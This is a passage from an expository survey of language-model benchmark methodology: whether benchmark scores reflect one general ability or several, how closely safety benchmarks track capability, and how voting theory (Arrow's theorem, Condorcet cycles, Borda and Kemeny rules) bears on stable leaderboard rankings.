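Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they follow a rising straight line, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they follow a falling straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Here algebra has a correlation of 0.91 with geometry, 0.62 with translation and 0.53 with summarising, and all six pairs of tests are positively correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human tests in 1904 and proposed that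 one general ability explained it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

Principal component analysis, the method Zhang and colleagues used, gives a first component for this table that weights all four tests equally and so ranks the models exactly as the mean does. This component accounts for 77% of the variation. The second component, the maths scores minus the language scores, accounts for another 19%.

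The other components can matter even when the first explains 77% of the variance. For example, models B and D have identical maths scores, although D is 20 points ahead on average. A buyer who needs only maths would gain nothing by paying more for D.

Factor analysis is a close relative. It treats each score as a mixture of abilities that the tests share and something peculiar to the test:

score on a test = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

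Factor analysis treats a model's score on a test as λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e, where the f's are the model's abilities, the λ's (called loadings) are how much the test depends on each ability, and e is everything peculiar to that test, including noise. Principal component analysis has no e, so one unusual test can distort a component. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues prefer factor analysis for this reason in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025).

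Neither method settles what the abilities are. One can describe the scores in the table as a general ability plus a leaning towards maths or language, or as a maths ability and a language ability with a correlation of 0.6. Both descriptions account for all but the same 4% of the variation, so some of the dispute between "one ability" and "several" is about words.

### The evidence for one large dimension

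Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set where each pair shared at least five models. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding drew on separate abilities, one would expect a much bigger gap between the last two figures.

Epoch AI also ran a component analysis on the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive and fairly similar weights, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled them in from the five most similar cases, which may have made the data look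 more orderly than they are.

A more complete table of results gives a higher figure. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor. They kept only one factor after parallel analysis, which discards any factor no larger than those found in random data. For a factor of that size, the typical correlation between two benchmarks has to be about 0.75, which is close to Epoch's median.

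According to Krakauer, the first component in human test results usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. At first glance, language models seem more one-dimensional than people.

### Why the correlations are so high

The comparison with people is misleading, partly because people who take a psychological test are usually not separated by several generations of improvement. Epoch AI notes that its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will put those two in the same order. Suppose two tests have a correlation of only 0.3 among models released in the same year, but average scores on both rise together so fast that the standard deviation between years is twice the standard deviation within a year. The correlation across all the models is then (0.3 + 4)/5, or 0.86.

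Krakauer used 19 models and five benchmarks to test how much of the correlation between benchmarks arises because newer models score higher on all of them. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in the raw scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below the line for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

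Model size has a similar effect. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Release date and size therefore explain part of the shared dimension but leave a substantial part unexplained.

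Other causes are harder to remove. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which alone may give the models similar strengths and gaps. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at and work on all of them at once. Many open models are slightly altered copies of a few others. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that treating such copies as independent makes results look more precise than they are, so a sample of 4,395 models contains much less information than its size suggests.

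### The evidence for several abilities

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed results for 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, where later studies found one. The researchers named the three factors comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling, meaning predicting the next word of ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping. Correlations between the factors were positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.51. These correlations, like those in the small table above, are compatible with a general ability behind them.

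Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept factors above a fixed size and aimed to account for 85% of the variation, which tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Their grouping is still informative because tests with the same format often fell under different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but the analysis grouped GPQA with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents.

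A change that raises one ability and lowers another is better evidence for several abilities than a count of factors, because a single general ability could not move in both directions. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models tuned to follow instructions did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures of ability using results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They tested the structures on answers left out of the fit. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the preferred structure gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general factor.

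The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the factor specific to IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, did not. The IFEval factor was much higher in models set up for conversation, while the factor specific to MuSR, a test of less formal reasoning, was lower in those models. The gain on IFEval was very consistent, but the loss on MuSR was not and is therefore less certain. Both results also come from comparing models made by different people, not from tuning one model and measuring the change.

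This study provides some support for both views. Ranking the models by the general factor alone agreed fairly well with the leaderboard (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. A single score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones among thousands and still be a poor guide to ranking the best.

Kearns argues that the large factor in such data is mostly a stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks share. When Kearns used a model that includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Using the curve without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because of the curve rather than the information about size. The thesis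 therefore shows that the 72% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but not that the general factor is only size. Kearns's model predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Epoch AI found a second component in its data, although it was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at office work and using a computer, and low if they did well at very hard mathematics and understanding video. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and other long tasks.

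In some areas, scores depend more on the combination of model and benchmark than on the model alone. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on 15 multilingual benchmarks. On tests of understanding, the choice of model accounted for 66.7% of the variation in scores. On tests of reasoning, the largest source of variation was the combination of model and benchmark, at 46.3%. A model that led on one multilingual reasoning test could easily trail on another, and an average over those tests would hide this. The exact percentages are unreliable because the study covered only seven models.

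### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that models have become less alike since 2024, as developers moved from building ever larger general models to adding specialised training, step-by-step reasoning and tools. The table gives the first component's share of the variation on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in three periods:

| Models released | Number of models | First component |
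|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is almost worthless as evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle period, the first component reached 64% in about one in 20 shuffles. With four models, chance would produce figures that large more often. Krakauer concedes that the four-model sample is too small for a test. None of the larger samples showed a statistically reliable second factor.

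The fall from 92% to 80% is slightly stronger evidence, because models released within a few months of each other differ little in age. But it still depends on only fifteen models. By 2024 the best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks. When real differences between models shrink, noise makes up more of the variation, and correlations fall even if nobody has specialised.

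Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off in which improving one ability weakens another. But the subtraction alone would produce about the same correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. Five sets of numbers with this constraint have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not a trade-off exists.

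The correlations after removing the time trend are more informative. GSM8K had a correlation of 0.90 with the coding test HumanEval but only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. Models that are good at school arithmetic also seem to be good at writing short programs, while the ability to answer hard science questions seems partly separate from both.

### One deep ability, or many bought separately

Even a very strong general factor would not show that one ability causes it. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether Spearman's factor is a real property of the mind or a summary of many separate processes that overlap or help one another to develop.

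Epoch AI describes two possible worlds for language models. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work, but every large developer works on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds, so a table of benchmark results would look much the same.

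Some AI systems have had a single skill, and others have had many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of text from the web began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on coding and long tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement were enough. Epoch adds that such training might also improve performance on other tasks, in which case the spending would be weak evidence.

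For comparing today's models on familiar kinds of work, a single score works about equally well in the deep world and the contingent world. The difference matters for a task that no developer has prepared for, because a high general score is a good reason to expect success there only in the deep world. It also matters for forecasts, because in the contingent world progress on every benchmark continues only as long as someone funds it.

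Epoch suggests distinguishing the deep world from the contingent world by testing models on something unusual that they cannot have seen in training. The results should follow the general dimension in the deep world but not in the contingent one. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make models look less general than they are.

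Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to a small trial of this idea, though for a different purpose. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing piece in a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across 10 models, the average result on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average result on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world.

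Results on the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, compared with 0.87 (from six models) with results on ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles. This looks like a separate visual ability, but with at most 10 models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Developers may also have trained on similar material, since the three tests are famous and the image puzzles came from an existing public dataset. A proper version of Epoch's test would need newly invented tasks and many more models, all released at about the same time.

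### Safety benchmarks that track capability

For most benchmarks, a strong correlation with general capability is at worst a sign of redundancy. It is a more serious problem for a safety benchmark, because a company could build a more capable model, see its safety score rise, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after this practice, tested how many benchmarks allow it.

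They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was its position on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. That component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. They did the same with the computation used in training, for the models where they could estimate it.

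Their first examples were two tests of whether a model gives answers that people prefer, which researchers often treated as measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its operators intend:

| | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, so MT-Bench correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks typically do with each other. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and that some safety properties did not improve as models grew.

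A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may really cause fewer accidents through simple mistakes, and a buyer is right to care about that. But the score then does not show whether a developer worked on safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that more capable models can do more harm when someone malicious uses them, and a benchmark that rises with capability will not show this. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

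Other studies have found the same problem in particular tests. Burnell and colleagues' analysis grouped BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with the mathematics tests under the reasoning factor. Desai and colleagues later compared bias and reasoning benchmarks, and their results suggest the same for BBQ.

One of Maimon and colleagues' eight factors is social and ethical judgement, although they used language models to name the factors. This suggests that some ethics tests contain information that other tests lack, but not that a high score on them is independent of capability. The method assumes that the factors are unrelated to each other, so it would separate out an ethics factor even if ethical judgement partly depended on general capability.

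Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how strongly it correlates with capability. They found that people could not reliably guess in advance which benchmarks would have a low correlation. The correlation also matters when tests are combined into one score. If a safety test closely follows capability, adding it to an index mostly counts capability again. If it does not, averaging it with dozens of capability tests will make a model's safety problems almost invisible, so it needs a separate score.

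## Whether disagreeing tasks can yield a stable ranking

Even when benchmarks have a lot in common, their tasks rarely rank all the models in the same order, so a combined ranking has to resolve the disagreements. People will trust that ranking less if it changes for reasons unrelated to the best models, such as the addition of a weak model. Voting theorists have studied this problem for more than two centuries, and benchmark researchers now borrow from their work.

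### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election. The models are the candidates, the tasks are the voters, and each task's ballot is its ranking of the models. Cardinal benchmarks, such as GLUE, average the models' scores across tasks, while ordinal benchmarks, such as the original HELM, use only these rankings, usually through the mean win rate.

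An election can fail to produce a winner even when every voter has a clear opinion. *Arrow's Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three voters rank three candidates as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority votes on each pair therefore form a loop called a Condorcet cycle.

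The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority votes. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each task can always produce a ranking and also meet these four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| No dictator | No single task fixes the order of every pair of models, whatever happens on the other tasks |
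| Pareto efficiency | A model that does better than another on every task ranks above it overall |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models are on the list |
| Universality | The rule works for every possible combination of task results, with at least three tasks and three models |

Arrow's original theorem concerns a fixed list of candidates. Zhang and Hardt let the list grow, because new models keep joining a leaderboard.

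Arrow's theorem shows that each rule it covers fails for some conceivable set of results. Those results may never occur, so the theorem does not make every ranking arbitrary. It also does not apply to the mean score, which uses the size of each lead as well as the order. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's with another's. Tasks, however, have scores, and if a point is worth the same on every task, adding or removing a third model cannot change how the mean score orders two others.

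When tasks are scored on different scales, the task with the largest numbers can almost determine the ranking by itself. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. Scores on the third task run from 10 to 15, while those on the first run only from 0 to 0.3. System A has the best average, mainly because of the third task, although system C is best on three of the six tasks and A on only two.

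### A tie broken by a weaker model

Zhang and Hardt show how the mean win rate breaks the third condition. Three models take nine tasks, and then a fourth model joins:

| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for 10 wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for 10 wins. Model 3 beats model 1 on five tasks and model 2 on two, for 7 wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each total by 27 because they count each model's comparison with itself as one it does not win. This lowers every win rate by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, and models 1 and 2 tie for first place.

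Model 1 beats the newcomer on six tasks, model 2 beats it on all nine, and model 3 beats it on two. The win rates become 16/36, 19/36 and 9/36, and model 2 now leads alone. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but its own rankings give 16/36. Model 2 leads either way.)

Models 1, 2 and 3 finished in the same order as before on every task. Model 4 lost to model 2 on all nine, yet adding it changed which model came first. A developer could therefore improve its own model's ranking by entering a slightly worse copy of it. Gordienko and colleagues, in their study of how to rig a benchmark, report that HELM's 2025 capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead of the win rate because win rates depend on which models are included and because tiny differences in score can change them a lot.

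### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

An example built to cause trouble does not show how unstable real benchmarks are, so Zhang and Hardt devised two measures. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

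In the example with three models, the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, which average 18. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and diversity is 1 − 72/1,944, or 0.96. If all nine tasks had ranked the models identically, the totals would be 9, 18 and 27, S would be 162, and diversity would be 0.

Sensitivity is how far the combined ranking can move under changes that should not matter. Zhang and Hardt measure the distance d between the old ranking r and a new ranking r′ as the share of pairs of models that swap order, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The Kendall's τ used earlier to compare rankings after equal training equals 1 − 2d when there are no ties. Then

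sensitivity = the largest d(r, r′) that any allowed change can produce

For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt test stability by adding models. They rank the top fifth of the list only against each other, then search the other four-fifths for the group of models whose addition changes that order most.

For cardinal benchmarks, the allowed change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays, a model that scored s on the task now scores

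αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that any model gets on the random answers. The random part is the same for every model, so their order on that task stays the same, but their scores move closer together.

This can still change the overall ranking. In the earlier example, model A scores 95, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 70, 65 and 65. Suppose the first task has four options per question, so p is 25, and only a fifth of its answers stay unchanged. A's score on that task falls to 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 25 = 39, and B's falls to 34. B now leads by 164 points to 159 in total, although A is still ahead on the first task and B on the other two.

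Zhang and Hardt use an approximate search because there are far too many combinations to try them all, so the true worst case may be larger than the figures they report.

### Results on eighteen benchmarks

Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones tended to be more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for the cardinal group and 0.61 for the ordinal group. Measuring sensitivity by the largest move of any single model lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.50.

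These three cardinal benchmarks illustrate the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | about 85 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | about 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | about 9 places |

OpenLLM is a leaderboard for models with downloadable weights, and its tests range from common sense to mathematics. In the worst case, more than half of all pairs of models swapped places, about as many as if the list had been shuffled at random. GLUE's tasks mostly agreed, yet one model could still move 62 places, so a particular model's rank can be erratic even when the ranking is fairly stable overall.

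Zhang and Hardt also built two artificial benchmarks. One repeated a single task 100 times, so it had no diversity, and the other gave every model random scores on 100 tasks, so it had maximum diversity. No real benchmark combined diversity and stability clearly better than a straight line between these extremes. As a check, they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 "tasks". The tasks agreed closely because they all involved the same job, and the ranking was nearly as stable as the one from the repeated task.

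OpenLLM's diversity is close to the 0.83 (1 − 1/6) that six completely unrelated rankings would average, so its tasks showed almost no agreement. SuperGLUE's 0.13 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.85 between tasks. But Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of OpenLLM's thousands of models. Among models with nearly the same average, those that are stronger on some tasks must be weaker on others, so selecting the leaders makes the tasks look less related than they are across the whole list. The result is therefore a reason for caution when ranking closely matched models, but it does not show that the six tests have nothing in common.

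The eleven ordinal benchmarks are also not independent evidence. Seven come from one suite for image generators and use the same 26 models, and three come from HELM and use the same 67. The top fifth of 26 models is five models, which form ten pairs, so a sensitivity of 0.4 on one of the image benchmarks means that four pairs swapped order. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores for some of these benchmarks.

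Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute, Social Foundations of Computation, publishes the method as a software package called *BenchBench* (2024). Its project page compares benchmarks by diversity and sensitivity, and other researchers can add their own benchmarks. The package description extends the trade-off to all multitask benchmarks, but eighteen cases can't show that it holds for all of them.

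### How irrelevant the changes are

The sensitivity figures give the worst case, in which someone chooses the noise or the extra models to change the ranking as much as possible. They do not measure how far a ranking usually moves. For example, equal noise on every task would not change the order under Zhang and Hardt's formula.

Adding this noise changes how much each task counts, because the random part of the score is the same for every model. The new ranking is therefore exactly the one a weighted average would give, with α as each task's weight. The search may replace 99% of a task's answers, and sometimes slightly more, which almost drops the task. Someone who wants a model for mathematics would consider it a relevant change if the mathematics test lost nearly all its weight. On this reading, much of the instability is ordinary disagreement about how much each task should count.

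Zhang and Hardt's milder version of the test is more persuasive. It kept at least half of every task's answers, so no task could count more than twice as much as another. On OpenLLM, 13% of model pairs still swapped order, and one model moved about 45 places. Few benchmark makers could explain why one task should not count twice as much as another, so a ranking that changes under such weights is hard to defend.

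The result for ordinal benchmarks does not have this problem, since leaderboards often add models, and adding a weak one should not affect the order of the best ones. But the correlation is also weaker for these benchmarks.

Part of the trade-off between task disagreement and stability follows from arithmetic. If all the tasks in a suite rank the models the same way, the overall ranking is stable because no weighting can change it. The new finding is that real benchmarks closely follow the line between the extremes.

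Diversity also includes disagreement caused by noise, so random scores produce the highest value. A suite can therefore become more stable without becoming narrower if its tasks have more questions or clearer scoring. In *DashArena* (2026), eight models built interactive data dashboards across 120 tasks. Rankings from 25 of the tasks had an average τ of 0.81 with the ranking from all 120. With 100 tasks, τ rose to 0.945, though a sample that large is bound to resemble the full set. Removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places. All of these tasks involve the same kind of work, so noise probably explains more of their disagreement than it does between mathematics and translation tasks.

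AI agents usually run inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and an agent leaderboard ranks combinations of model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a single benchmark may have tested too few combinations to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In that case, working out which model is better requires testing the same models in other scaffolds, and adding tasks for the same combinations helps little.

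### How often real results form cycles

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every conceivable set of results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined whether real results are that unruly. They used HELM's records of 23 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with metrics as the voters instead of tasks. On the subject of formal logic, for example, three models had these results:

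| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This is a Condorcet cycle in real data. Gordienko and colleagues tried every set of three metrics from a list of six and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank over the three metrics in the table. In 44 subjects, adding a single model could reverse the order of two models already in the ranking.

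Those counts include every subject in which the researchers found even one example. To see how often cycles occur, they tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. Majority votes between pairs of models produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with the 66.64% expected from random rankings.

The 93.65% is an average over easy and hard cases. Four of the six metrics in this experiment were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct, so they agreed. With three of these accuracy metrics, the ranking was always consistent. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, it was consistent in 80.84% of cases.

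Consistent rankings also become less common as more models are compared. With three metrics, 98.3% of rankings were consistent for sets of three models and 80.0% for sets of nine. Random rankings would have been consistent 94.4% and 14.2% of the time. Real results are therefore more consistent than chance, especially for sets of nine, but a leaderboard with dozens of models would probably have cycles more often than these small sets.

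### Single-peaked rankings

Gordienko and colleagues explain this order with conditions that rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. A set of rankings is single-peaked if someone can place the models along a line so that, on each metric, results get steadily worse in both directions from the best model.

MMLU's questions about human aging provide an example, with each metric ranking the models from best to worst:

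| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. The middle model must then win, and GPT-4-0613 does beat GPT-4-1106 on time and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length. The same holds for any odd number of metrics with single-peaked rankings. If the metrics are sorted by the position of their best model, the best model on the middle metric beats every rival on a majority of metrics.

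Condorcet's rankings fail this test however one arranges the candidates, as Morreau (2025) notes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Each of the three candidates comes last on one ballot, but the test requires that the candidate in the middle of the line never come last.

Gordienko and colleagues describe two other conditions that prevent cycles. One holds if any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric puts one whole group above the other. The second holds if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. At least one of the three conditions held on all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics. But a ranking can be consistent without meeting any of them, so they recommend working through several steps:

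1. Turn each metric's results on a task into a ranking of the models, and check whether the rankings meet one of the three conditions. If they do, rank the models by majority votes between pairs.
2. If they do not, hold the majority votes anyway. Report the ranking if it is complete and has no cycle.
3. If there is a cycle, look for a model that still beats every other model, and choose that one.
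4. If there is no such model, find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Publish this group as a shortlist, along with the comparisons that conflict, and let the purpose decide. A user who cares most about accuracy should take the most accurate model in the group.

They then advise checking whether the result survives small changes in the data. They tested this by randomly resampling the MMLU questions for cases that had a consistent ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%, so readers can trust first place more than the full ranking.

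The steps are most useful when the conditions fail. Gordienko and colleagues applied them to 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, using results for seven older machine learning methods on accuracy, training time and running time. Only four datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent ranking, and another 21 had one method that beat every other. For 18 of the remaining 19, the steps narrowed the seven methods to a shortlist.

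*Beyond Arrow* answers Zhang and Hardt only in part, because it treats the metrics within one task as the voters. It helps a buyer weighing accuracy against speed, but someone combining 57 accuracy scores faces different disagreements. Gordienko and colleagues propose combining the subject rankings afterwards by choosing the one that best represents the others, but they illustrate this only on a few sets of models whose rankings had no cycles on any subject.

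Gordienko and colleagues' separate study of rigging comes closer to an answer because it treats tasks as voters. On both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they found one model that beat each of its rivals on more tasks than it lost, so neither benchmark had a cycle at the top, though there may have been cycles lower down.

### What each rule gives up

Since no rule based only on rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions, choosing one means deciding which failure is easiest to live with. This is what four rules make of Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks:

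| Rule | Three models | After model 4 joins | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 1 and 2 tie, then 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Other models can change the order of a pair |
| Kemeny consensus | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | The same, and it is hard to compute for long lists |
| Pairwise majority | Cycle | Cycle | There may be no ranking |
| Partial ranking | No order | 2 above 4, nothing else | It may leave most pairs unranked |

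The Borda count adds up each model's ranks across tasks and places the model with the lowest total first. Without ties, it produces the same order as the mean win rate. It is easy to calculate and always gives a ranking. MTEB, a test suite for systems that turn text into numbers for search, uses it. However, the ranking depends on which models are included, and a model that beats each rival on most tasks can still miss first place. Suppose three tasks rank the models in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B on three of the five tasks and also beats C on three, but B comes first because its ranks total 8 and A's total 9.

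The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the task results, counted over every pair of models on every task. For the three models above, the order 1, 2, 3 has 10 disagreements out of 27, and every other order has at least 12. Adding model 4 does not change this order, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. When only models 1 and 3 are compared, model 3 ranks first because it wins on five of the nine tasks. Adding model 2 moves model 1 above model 3.

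Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny consensus because a model that beats every rival always comes first. The rule is also consistent, meaning that if two halves of a suite produce the same complete ranking, the whole suite does too. But finding the consensus can take an impractical amount of computing, since even 20 models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. They therefore use the Borda count as an approximation. Its ranking never has more than five times the minimum number of disagreements, but a model that beats every rival may not come first.

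Their simulations still favour using ranks over averaging scores. They created 20 systems with a known order, then reversed that order on some of the 20 tasks. Averaging produced a badly wrong ranking after two to five reversed tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed. A Borda count, first over the items within each task and then over the tasks, produced an equally wrong ranking only after ten or eleven. However, the reversed tasks could have more widely spread scores than the others, and averages are especially vulnerable to that.

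Missing results further complicate the choice of method. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares the Kemeny method with a similar method that maximises the average Kendall's τ. The two produce the same ranking when every input ranking is complete, but can produce different ones when some input rankings leave models out.

Pairwise majority compares two models without regard to any others, but it may produce a cycle, and the shortlist does not always narrow the choice much. In the nine-task example, the shortlist contains all four models, including model 4, which does worse than model 2 on every task.

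A partial ranking avoids these contradictions by leaving some pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) ranks one method above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. The paper compares three optimizers, which are procedures for training neural networks, by speed and final performance on eight problems. It then looks for the most typical and the most unusual of the eight resulting partial rankings. The most unusual came from an older type of network trained on *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer beat two improved versions of itself, a result that averaging over the eight problems would have hidden.

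A partial ranking places one model above another only if the first matches or beats the second on every criterion. This can still order many pairs when there are only two criteria, but when the criteria are 57 tasks, it almost never orders close rivals.

The choice of voting rule does not always change the ranking. In DashArena, three rules put the eight models in the same order. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports a case with no cycles, in which three rules also agreed after metrics that did not work properly on the data were removed. The paper recommends checking for faulty metrics before blaming the voting rule. It compared fewer models, or more similar ones, than the studies that found cycles, so this agreement may not carry over to a large leaderboard.

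## How the choice and weighting of tasks decide the winner

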